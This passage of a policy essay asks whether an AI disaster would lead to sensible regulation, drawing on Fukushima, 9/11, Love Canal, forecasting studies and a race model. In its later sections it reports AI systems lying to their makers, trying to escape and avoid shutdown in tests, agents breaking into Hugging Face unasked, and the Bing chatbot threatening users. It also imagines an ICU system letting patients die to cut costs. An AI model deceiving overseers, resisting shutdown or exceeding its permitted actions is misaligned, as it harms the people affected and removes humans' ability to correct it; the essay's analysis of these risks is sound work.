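The disaster argument assumes that whatever governments do after an AI disaster will reduce the larger risk. But reactions to past disasters have sometimes led to deaths or lost liberties. A government can overreact, taking precautions that cause more harm than they prevent. People can guard against the wrong risk, usually the one they have just seen in the news. And a government can take emergency powers and keep them long after the emergency. Researchers have estimated the harm from some of these failures, though the best-known estimates are less reliable than the people who quote them tend to admit.

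### Too much: nuclear power after Fukushima

By May 2012, fourteen months after the Fukushima accident, all of Japan's reactors had stopped. They had supplied over 30 per cent of the country's electricity. Power companies restarted old coal, oil and gas plants and imported more fuel, and household electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, examined whether dearer electricity killed people. Most Japanese homes use electric air conditioners for heating as well as cooling, so a family that economises in January sits in a colder room, and cold strains the heart. Hokkaido had got 44 per cent of its electricity from reactors and Chugoku, in the west, only 3 per cent. Prices therefore rose by different amounts and at different times, for reasons that had nothing to do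 with the residents' health. Using monthly figures for 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014, the economists estimated three effects:

- When the price rose by 10 per cent, households cut their use by about 3 per cent, roughly two months later.
- Each extra hour below freezing raised the monthly death rate by about 0.028 per cent, compared with an hour at 15 to 19°C.
- A 10 per cent price rise added about 0.01 percentage points to the effect of a freezing hour.

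Together these imply about 320 extra deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28 per cent of Japan's population, so if people elsewhere reacted the same way, the national total was 1,280 / 0.28, or a little over 4,500.

Radiation from the accident has killed far fewer people. Neidell and colleagues cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, so most of the deaths attributed to the accident also came from a precaution. But those two figures total 1,362, which is more than the 1,280 deaths attributed to higher prices in the big cities. The claim that higher prices killed more people than the accident therefore depends on the national extrapolation, which assumes that winters and habits elsewhere resemble those in the big cities.

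The finding held when the economists left out the cold northern regions. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, who studied the same period, attributed extra deaths to campaigns urging people to save electricity. They found those deaths in hot weather, where Neidell and colleagues found no significant effect. Neither study shows that Japan should have kept every reactor running. The accident had just discredited the regulator, and some pause for inspections was reasonable. But the first reactor to pass the new regulator's rules did not restart until August 2015, and much of the harm came from the length of the shutdown.

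Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of Fukushima and the last three in 2023. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly records of each power plant's output and machine learning to predict what the plants would have produced had the closed reactors stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated the cost of the change at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution from burning fossil fuels.

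An earlier draft, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), gave higher figures of about $12 billion and 1,100 deaths a year. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* uses that draft's death figure. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a campaign group that favours nuclear power, gives 24,000 premature deaths in all, or about 1,600 a year over fifteen years.

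One objection is that Germany might have built less wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. According to emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary of the research, the result holds after allowing for faster investment in renewables. A harder question is what avoiding an accident is worth. Suppose another Fukushima would cost €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government's estimate for the first. Closing the reactors would then pay for itself if it removed a yearly risk of at least

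3 / 200 = 1.5 per cent

at the low end of the estimated cost, or 4 per cent at the high end. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) and had two accidents of that size. At that rate, the ten reactors that Germany had closed by the end of 2017 would have had a yearly risk of about 0.14 per cent between them. The accident cost could be several times too low and the conclusion would survive.

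Germany's government had agreed to phase out nuclear power a decade before Fukushima, then extended the reactors' lives in 2010, so its reaction to the disaster was mostly a return to an older policy, not simply panic. The phase-out was also popular: emLab cites a 2015 survey in which 81 per cent of Germans supported it. Voters may reasonably accept sacrifices to be rid of a danger they dread, but it is less clear that they knew these included deaths from coal smoke.

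### The wrong risk: American roads after 9/11

After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is much more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that about 1,600 people died on the roads over the next year because they or others had avoided planes, six times the 256 who died aboard the four flights.

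He compared the number of fatal crashes in each month from October 2001 to September 2002 with the average for the same month in 1996–2000. That average was a good baseline because the yearly figures had barely changed, and the months just before the attacks had only about nine more fatal crashes each than the average. After subtracting those nine a month, he found 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives 1,595 deaths. The timing of changes in traffic fits his explanation. Traffic on rural interstate highways, where people drive long distances, had been growing by about 1 per cent a year before the attacks. It grew by 5.2 per cent in the following three months, and both the extra traffic and the extra crashes disappeared after about a year.

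Others reached very different totals for the last three months of 2001. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) allowed for weather, road conditions and long-term trends. The University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) reports a projection from the trend of earlier months. *Driving under the influence (of stress)* (Su, Tran, Wirtz and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed figures Gigerenzer used in an earlier paper.

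| Estimate | Extra road deaths, October to December 2001 |
|---|---|
| Gigerenzer | About 336 |
| Blalock and colleagues | About 980, at 327 a month |
| University of Michigan | 1,018 |
| Su and colleagues | No significant national rise, but a rise in the Northeast |

The finding that driving did not rise nationally is weaker than it looks, because the test used only nine monthly figures and could easily have missed a real increase. The rise in deaths is better established than the explanation that people drove instead of flying. The Michigan researchers found the largest increase on local roads, which people do not use as a substitute for flying. Su and colleagues also found more fatal accidents involving drink or drugs in the Northeast, and suggest that people living near the attacks were under stress and drove worse. Nobody asked the families of the drivers who died whether those drivers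 would otherwise have flown, and a reply to Gigerenzer, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, warns of an ecological fallacy, meaning a mistaken inference from totals to individuals.

So more people probably died on the roads, and fear of flying probably accounts for some of those deaths. But those travellers were making private choices, and an argument about regulation needs a case in which the rules caused the harm. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013), a post on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes an example. New airport checks made short flights slower and more expensive, so some passengers drove instead, and one study estimated that this caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year. The checks remained after fear of flying faded, which took about a year.

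The harm also depends on the alternatives people have. In March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spaniards took the train less for two months, but Gigerenzer reports that they did not drive more, and that road deaths fell. He suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and decades of experience with terrorism.

### Powers that outlast the emergency: the USA PATRIOT Act

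The powers that Congress granted after 9/11 lasted longer than the internment of Japanese Americans, which ended with the war. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. The House had passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Earlier that month a House committee had unanimously approved a more cautious bill, but the leadership replaced it with one closer to what the administration wanted, and members voted on the new text within hours of seeing it.

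Nobody could have written such a long law from scratch in six weeks, and much of it came from earlier proposals. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for wider use of "roving" wiretaps, which follow a person from one telephone to another, but Congress left this out of its 1996 terrorism law. In 2000 the administration proposed that orders for tracing phone calls also cover the internet. That year a House committee approved new powers against money laundering, but the measure stalled. This history fits Kingdon's idea of solutions waiting for a problem, which applies equally to measures a legislature has rejected and those it has neglected.

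Congress did take one precaution, making sixteen of the surveillance provisions expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. One of the two it kept temporary was section 215, which let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. The government persuaded a secret court that this covered records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this bulk collection only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked the court's order. An official privacy board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and section 215's wider powers lapsed in 2020.

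The act also let police search a home and tell the owner later, and that provision never had an expiry date. Police came to use it mostly in drug cases, and in 2013 fewer than 1 per cent of the requests concerned terrorism.

Other parts of the act were a sensible response to the attacks. They made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share evidence. Each group had held separate pieces of the evidence about the hijackers, much as the army and navy had each held part of the evidence before Pearl Harbor. The 9/11 Commission thought these provisions were beneficial on balance. Congress's mistake was to pass everything as one package that almost no legislator dared oppose. The expiry dates forced Congress to vote again several times, but legislators could not judge section 215 properly while its main use was secret.

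### Why doubters stay silent

Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a law professor, offer an explanation for such lopsided votes in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and argue that this habit and two social pressures can reinforce one another. People who know little about a danger rely on what others seem to believe. People who privately doubt it stay silent or repeat what everyone else is saying, because they don't want to look callous or foolish. As the doubters fall silent and the examples multiply, the danger seems more certain to the next person who hears of it. This can happen even if everyone involved is behaving rationally. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade, and people who deliberately try to start one "availability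 entrepreneurs".

Their main case is Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York. By 1953 a chemical company had put more than 21,000 tons of waste into an abandoned canal, covered it and sold the land to the school board for a dollar. A school and a neighbourhood went up around it. The canal overflowed after heavy rain in 1976, and local newspapers began to report residents' health fears. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, organised her neighbours and took the story to national television. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency.

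Within days scientists were suggesting that officials had exaggerated the danger, but by then anyone who urged caution risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 an expert panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had no visible effect on events. Someone leaked a flawed study before other scientists could review it. The study had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Residents took two federal officials hostage that May, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress passed the Superfund law for cleaning up waste sites that year, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

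Kuran and Sunstein consider the danger unproven, citing later health studies that found nothing abnormal among the residents and a 1982 federal survey of 6,000 samples that found no contamination. Gibbs drew the opposite lesson, that governments protect people from poisoning only when people force them to. The science is also less settled than Kuran and Sunstein's article suggests. In 1983 Congress's technology office concluded that the available information could not show whether the area was safe. A long-term study by New York's health department, completed after the article appeared, found more premature births than expected among mothers who had lived there before the evacuation. The small number of residents makes it hard to prove either that the area was dangerous or that it was safe.

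They readily admit that opening with a vivid story exploits readers' reliance on the availability heuristic. The same caution applies to the examples of Japan's reactors and America's roads, which became famous because something seemed to have gone wrong.

The heuristic can also lead people to neglect risks. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) observe in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people tend to act when they can recall relevant events and do nothing when they cannot. Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe, so the heuristic could make people ignore the danger now and overreact to it after a disaster.

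### The case for acting after a disaster

People who defend laws made after disasters say that a disaster is evidence. Before 2011, a Japanese official could sincerely believe that a modern plant in a rich country would not lose all its power and melt down. Anyone who became more worried after Fukushima had learned something. But a disaster is weaker evidence about dangers that differ from it. The evidence from Fukushima was strongest for old reactors on coasts exposed to tsunamis, and not all of the governments that reacted most strongly had such reactors.

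Defenders also say that legislators can repair a hasty law, but the record is mixed. Japan has restarted some of its reactors. Germany has begun dismantling its own, and a later government that regretted the decision could not easily undo it. Congress took almost fourteen years to end the bulk collection of phone records, and acted only after a leak. Legislators can realistically repair a measure when it is physically reversible and somebody outside the government can see how it is working.

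The best argument for a flawed law passed after a disaster is that the alternative may be no law at all. Kuran and Sunstein concede much of this. They write that availability campaigns often bring benefits by overcoming public apathy, and that publicity about Love Canal was crucial to passing Superfund, although federal officials had been drafting a law before the story broke. They would keep the campaigns but check the results through scientific review, cost-benefit analysis and an official website where anyone could compare risks. The American drug law of 1938 might have passed those checks easily, since safety tests cost little compared with a hundred deaths and did not push patients towards anything more dangerous.

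In the worst of these cases, officials and travellers compared a frightening danger with safety, when they should have compared it with whatever they would use instead. People replaced nuclear power with coal or heated their homes less, and they drove instead of flying. They could have checked the alternative even in a hurry. That check would not have caught the problem with the phone-records programme, where the harm was to privacy and the remedy was more openness.

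### An AI "Chernobyl moment"

Worry about overreaction has become an argument for regulating AI early. In 2025 Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, published an article addressed to the officials then drafting President Trump's AI Action Plan. The article uses "Chernobyl moment" for much the same sequence of events that Russell's unnamed company chief had in mind. But it treats such a moment as something the United States must avoid, because the public backlash could cripple AI development.

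The argument is based on the history of nuclear power. In the early 1970s more than half of Americans supported expanding it, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed expansion. The article cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and says that countries became more than 90 per cent less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl. A serious AI incident, perhaps a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, could turn opinion in the same way, since most Americans are already more concerned than excited about AI. Congress might then pass sweeping restrictions, delaying new medicines and letting China take the lead.

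To prevent this, the article proposes what it calls "lightweight oversight". The government would keep the technical staff of its AI Safety Institute, whom officials were reportedly planning to dismiss, and have them test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. It would run a central system for reporting AI incidents, so that legislators could write rules to address specific faults. It would also agree with companies in advance on who does what in a crisis. A few months later, the government kept the institute but renamed it.

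This is a shrewd argument because it gives people who dislike regulation a reason to want some. The proposals are also cheap, and the incident reports would help correct a cascade in either direction. But the nuclear history is more complicated than the percentages suggest. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, so the accident hastened a decline that had already begun. The article also never shows that light oversight would be enough to prevent the feared incident. If testing reveals that a model is dangerous, someone must have the authority to keep it off the market.

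People who accept all of the article's predictions could still disagree about whether to dread them. Germany's nuclear shutdown did harm because it replaced a fairly safe technology with a worse one, coal. If frontier AI is fairly safe too, a long halt after one accident would be the same kind of mistake. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 or 20 per cent would see that halt as the first proportionate response.

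## Would an AI disaster be recognised as one, and lead to restraint?

A government can respond to an AI disaster only if people see that AI was responsible. The argument that it takes a disaster to get AI governed therefore assumes that people will recognise AI's role, that a survivable disaster will come before an irreversible one, and that governments will react by restraining AI. Many of the people most worried about AI doubt all three assumptions, although a public scare would seem to help their cause.

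### Would it come in time?

The doubt goes back to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Each person looks to the others to judge whether there is an emergency, while trying to look calm.

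Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no fire alarm, meaning no moment before its arrival when respectable people agreed that it was close. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because alarms are often false. But it lets everyone leave without looking foolish, because they all know that the others have heard it. With AGI, even the experts doing the work might not know that it was close. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, and three years later he produced one.

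The essay is about foreseeing a technology, and a disaster that killed thousands would be much harder to ignore than smoke. Something like an alarm has also sounded since the essay was published. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Worrying about extinction became respectable, but all three companies kept building more capable systems.

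Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, argues that a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and learn from: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and governments might learn a lesson about weaker systems. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say the danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, companies could say a cleverer model would have detected the trick.

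That argument is convincing about misuse, but less so about a system that escapes its operators' control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, but they still did something dangerous that nobody had asked them to do. A similar accident that killed people would draw attention to the right danger, which is loss of control.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect most such signs to be easy to dismiss. Around 2010, people said that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the public has mostly paid little attention, partly because the tests were contrived and the behaviour was rare. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, and each new attempt to deceive or escape may be too similar to the last to make news, being only slightly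 more competent.

A disaster might help engineers even if it didn't lead politicians to act. Air accident investigators have made flying very safe by studying crashes, and some people think small AI accidents would be useful mainly because engineers could learn from them in the same way. In 1967 a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a ground rehearsal. NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. But *If Anyone Builds It* points out that AI companies cannot yet trace a failure in this way. They retrain the model until the bad behaviour is rare, often without knowing what produced it. If that remains true, they would learn much less from an accident than NASA learned from the fire.

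### Would people take it as a warning?

People can observe a power cut or a threatening message from a chatbot, but they have to infer that it is a warning, and whether they do depends on what they already believe. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is therefore promising very little, since they will consider an event a warning shot only if it makes them worry.

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened several users. People who already feared AI saw a hostile system that happened to be powerless. Most others thought it was funny, and Microsoft dealt with it mainly by limiting the length of conversations. Adults also laugh when a four-year-old threatens to kill them, but they have good reason to expect that the child will grow out of it, and nobody has comparable reason to expect that of AI.

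People would not always recognise an AI disaster as one, even if it caused deaths. Suppose hospitals let an AI system manage the machines in their intensive care units, and the system reduces cost and suffering by letting several thousand patients die. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One might blame a power failure and another a faulty software update, while lawyers looked for whatever explanation protected their clients. A victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Some might start arguing about whether such patients should be kept alive.

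Some campaigners for a pause in AI development conclude that they must explain the risk to the public before an accident happens, and in general terms, because nobody can predict which accident it will be. They point to the release of ChatGPT. A few people had already thought hard about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation without anyone programming the rules of grammar, and some of them changed careers when ChatGPT did so. Millions of other people, who had not considered the question beforehand, used it to write emails.

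A forecasting study gives some idea of how much a disaster might change sceptics' minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events. The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 debating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They also said what they would forecast if various things happened by 2030. The table gives the median answers.

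| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event, according to sceptics | Sceptics' forecast of catastrophe if it happened | Worried group's forecast if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning shot | 3% | 0.25% | 32% |
| Escalating warning shots, with growing numbers of deaths | 0.2% | 0.32% | 37% |
| Escalating warning shots, in a second version of the question | 0.25% | 1.30% | 17% |
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.00% | 25% |

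If none of these things happened, the sceptics' forecast was 0.10 per cent in each case. A single warning shot raised it to 0.25 per cent. People who doubt the value of warning shots like to quote this rise, sometimes wrongly attributing it to an escalating series of disasters. The escalating series raised the forecast to 0.32 per cent in one version of the question and to 1.30 per cent, a thirteenfold rise, in the other.

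The sceptics were not moving so little because logic forced them to. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.10 per cent chance and the escalating series a 0.2 per cent chance could, without contradiction, put the chance of catastrophe after such a series as high as

0.10 / 0.2 = 50 per cent.

But they were forecasting existential catastrophe, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined as extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. A sceptic could become far more worried about AI disasters that killed a billion people and barely change their forecast. Most participants also seem to have forecast what they thought would happen, including the public reaction. If they expected a disaster to make governments act, their forecasts would have risen less. That may be why the worried group's forecast fell to 17 per cent in one version,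 although it rose in the other. With eleven people in each group, a few changed answers can move the median a long way.

People can also support regulation without forecasting a high chance of catastrophe. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high. A finding by evaluators that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown need not involve any deaths, but it would have raised the sceptics' forecast about as much as the more alarming version of the escalating disasters.

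### Eight tests

In mid-2026 a group of analysts who want to halt frontier AI development listed eight conditions an event would have to meet to lead to effective restraint. The table applies them to an AI-assisted pandemic and an AI-assisted cyberattack on infrastructure, broadly following the analysts' reasoning.

| Condition | What it requires | Pandemic | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a real chance of happening | Plausible | Very plausible |
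| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Doubtful | Probably met |
| Visceral | People feel its effects | Met | Met if daily life stops |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to be a shared moment | Met | Doubtful |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed | Met | Doubtful |
| Attribution | People believe AI caused it | Probably fails | Probably met |
| Backlash against AI | It turns people against further AI development | Probably fails | Probably fails |
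| Response available | A good policy is ready, with advocates | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

An engineered pandemic would frighten everyone, but investigators might never show that AI had helped create it. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza began, and a pathogen designed with AI may look no different from any other. The best evidence might be the attacker's conversations with a chatbot, but a company may keep those only if its software flagged them as dangerous. Software that failed to stop the attacker may also have failed to flag the conversations. The company would have good reason not to disclose anything it found. A careful attacker could spread the questions over several accounts and models, or run an openly available model on a private computer, which would leave no company records.

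Even with proof of AI's role in a pandemic, people might want more AI. Researchers would be using it to design vaccines and track the disease, and companies would ask for help to speed up this work. A severe pandemic could also leave governments too exhausted to deal with anything else while AI development continued.

A cyberattack is easier to trace to AI. When attackers used AI agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which code changed revealed the agents' involvement. But after three decades of talk about a "cyber Pearl Harbor", hardly anyone would be surprised by such an attack, and people may get used to them if they grow worse gradually. Visible disruption affects public reaction more than technical skill does. The petrol queues that followed the 2021 pipeline attack made a deeper impression than the more sophisticated attack on Ukraine's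 power grid, which was over within hours.

Cyberattacks also give people a reason to want better AI. After an attack, Anthropic defended releasing its models by saying that the abilities attackers misuse are also crucial for defence. If a hostile government carried out an attack, the public would probably be angry at that government. Repeated attacks that AI defences failed to stop might eventually change these reactions by making the companies' argument less convincing.

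The eight conditions are probably too strict as a general rule. The ozone hole would have failed at least one of them, because it was not sudden, yet it helped bring about the Montreal Protocol. How strict the conditions should be also depends on the aim, and the analysts were asking what would stop the development of superintelligence. The 2021 pipeline attack failed several of the conditions and still led to mandatory security rules, so a similar attack assisted by AI could well lead to compulsory incident reports or tests of new models. Backlash against AI is the hardest condition to do without, because a frightened public that wants more AI will not hold it back.

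### Would the rivals in a race slow down?

Suppose that both sides in a race to build AGI do recognise the danger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that they would race anyway, however bad they thought a failure would be. One side deploys AGI first and becomes the leader, while the other becomes the follower. The model has five quantities:

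- *V* is the value of an AGI that works safely.
- *π* is the probability that it does.
- *S* is the share of *V* that goes to the follower.
- *D* is the loss that each side suffers if the AGI is not safe.
- *I* is what the leader spends on deployment.

The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines because an unsafe AGI harms everyone. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's removes it, so the advantage of leading is

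(1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*.

Each side prefers leading to following whenever this is positive, whatever the value of *D*. Tan contrasts this with the Cold War, when a country that did not strike first could still hope to live in peace, so a more destructive war was a stronger reason to hold back. Holding back on AGI does not protect a country from a rival's unsafe AGI.

In an example with invented numbers, *V* = 1,000, *π* = 0.8, *S* = 0 and *I* = 100. After a warning shot, each side raises its estimate of what it would lose in a failure from 2,000 to 5,000.

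| Payoff | Before the warning shot | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 800 − 400 − 100 = 300 | 800 − 1,000 − 100 = −300 |
| Follower | −400 | −1,000 |
| Advantage of leading over following | 700 | 700 |
| Each side, if neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

After the warning shot, even the winner expects a loss from deploying, yet leading is still 700 better than following. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region". The region widens as *D* grows. In the example, it covers values of *V* between 125 and 625 before the warning shot and between 125 and 1,375 after it.

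Tan's comparison leaves out the table's last row, which changes the result. Before the warning shot, a side that broke an agreement to wait would gain 300. Afterwards it would lose 300, so each side would rather wait if it trusted the other to do the same. By Tan's account, Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached this more hopeful conclusion with a 2025 RAND Corporation model, in which restraint can hold once the harm from failure exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the model describes a choice made before a race begins, whereas rivals already racing must assume that the other side will continue. Tan may be right, but this is an assumption about trust, which inspections could change. Amodei and Hassabis, who say they would stop if everyone else did, seem to be asking for the outcome in the last row.

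Losses from failure also need not be equal. A government could penalise only the leader if its AGI proved unsafe. In the example, the chance of failure is 0.2, so a penalty of 3,500 would cancel the advantage of 700. Tan proposes something similar, a large deposit that a developer would forfeit for deploying AGI without an independent safety certificate. He admits that no deposit could be big enough to cover global ruin, but a smaller one would still discourage some risks.

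Tan concludes that a warning shot could work if it led to penalties like these or to an agreement to share the benefits, which is roughly what believers in a warning shot expect it to do. The model is therefore a good argument against expecting companies to restrain themselves after a disaster, but it is little help in predicting whether a government would restrain them. The model is more worrying for a race between the United States and China, because no government has authority over both.

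A disaster might also lower the rivals' estimate of *π*, and *π* does not cancel out. But in the example, it would have to fall from 80 to 10 per cent before leading stopped being attractive. The prize for second place matters more. If the follower got 40 per cent of the value, the advantage of leading would drop from 700 to 60. Several AI companies have found plenty of customers without being first. Tan assumes that AGI would give its first owner lasting dominance, but nobody knows whether it would.

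The model's most troubling result is that a warning shot can speed up the race when each company thinks it is more careful than its rival. If a company believes its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, the harm from a disaster, *D*, no longer cancels out, and adds 0.1 × *D* to the advantage of leading. In the example, this added amount rises from 200 before the warning shot to 500 after it, which gives the most safety-minded company a stronger reason to hurry. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

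### What does COVID-19 suggest?

Soares and others have treated the response to COVID-19 as a trial run for AI. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory accidents, especially in gain-of-function research that makes viruses deadlier or more contagious. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but If Anyone Builds It argues that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments. Few scientists do this work, governments pay for much of it, and no large industry depends on it. Yet in August 2025 most of the world still did little to restrict it. The argument is that if some twenty million deaths did not lead governments to ban something so easy to give up, a smaller AI disaster is very unlikely to make them stop one of the world's richest industries.

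In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until there was a new policy, but the order covered only federal money.

Critics think the argument rests too much on one case. Governments have dealt sensibly with other dangers, sometimes before anyone was hurt. In the late 1990s, they and many companies spent heavily to stop computers from failing when the year changed to 2000. From 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons to keep them out of the wrong hands. In 1998, four years after astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter, NASA set out to find nearly all the large asteroids that pass near the Earth. A government can also fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, because different people are in charge and different lobbies are involved.

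The campaign for pandemic preparedness was also young and fairly weak. Its supporters got $30 billion into an early version of President Biden's main spending bill, but had little public support and too few allies to keep it there. People who work on American legislation often expect a major reform to take six to ten years, so failure within two or three did not prove the cause was hopeless. Some British advocates had a much better experience and came away thinking officials were easy to influence.

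Pessimists reply that these successes were much easier than controlling AI would be. Nobody makes money from asteroids, and repairing old software did not mean giving up a valuable product. To restrain AI, governments would have to do better than they did in any of these cases, and their response to COVID-19 gave little sign that they could.

COVID-19 shows that governments can fail to adopt a cheap precaution that experts had already recommended, even after an enormous disaster. But because the origin of COVID-19 is uncertain, it is a poor guide to a disaster that everyone blames on AI, and a better one to an AI-assisted pandemic, whose cause might remain just as uncertain.

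### Leaders with their own lives at stake

A more hopeful argument is that most of these comparisons are of the wrong kind. Politicians can often wait for a public outcry before acting on floods, oil spills or unsafe medicines, because these are unlikely to kill them. A loss of control over AI could kill them too, and if they understood that, they might treat it like the threat of war with a powerful enemy and act before anyone had died. On this view, the public and its leaders are inattentive or misinformed, and can learn about the danger without a disaster.

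Attention to AI risk has grown without a disaster. Three of the six worried forecasters who lowered their estimates during the 2023 study said they did so because politicians and the public had become more interested in AI risk after the release of GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a September 2026 post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. Coxon accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction.

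Some who share the worry doubt that understanding the danger is enough to bring restraint. Most people form beliefs like this emotionally, and an abstract prediction seldom frightens them the way an event does. Frightened leaders may also make matters worse, because a government that treats AI as a matter of national survival could decide to build the most powerful systems itself.

Supporters of the hopeful view often cite nuclear weapons, because governments understood their power before anyone had exploded one. But Britain and the United States responded by building a bomb, largely because they feared Germany would build one first. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed abolishing nuclear weapons. The Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested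 its own bomb in 1949.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a direct line between their capitals or a ban on most nuclear tests until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had known for years what a nuclear war would do. The crisis killed far fewer people than a nuclear war would have, but it brought both men close to one.

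## Do warnings without a disaster cause hostility or complacency?

The Cuban missile crisis was a near miss that made two governments more careful, but a near miss can also make people careless if they take their luck as proof that they were safe. Similarly, when someone predicts a catastrophe and none comes, listeners may become complacent. They may also turn against the person who warned them and the rules that person proposed. Most of the evidence on these reactions comes from weather forecasting and health campaigns, where researchers can observe how thousands of people respond to warnings.

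### Near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or was saved only by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not, because they felt safer.

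Some relaxation is reasonable, since every safe outcome is slight evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of disaster each time she runs a procedure is either 1 or 20 per cent, and considers the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is 10.5 per cent, and one safe run should lower it to about 9.5. But suppose she learns that the run was a near miss, and that near misses are twice as common as disasters. She would then expect them in 2 per cent of runs of the safer kind and 40 per cent of the more dangerous kind. The probability that her procedure is the dangerous kind becomes

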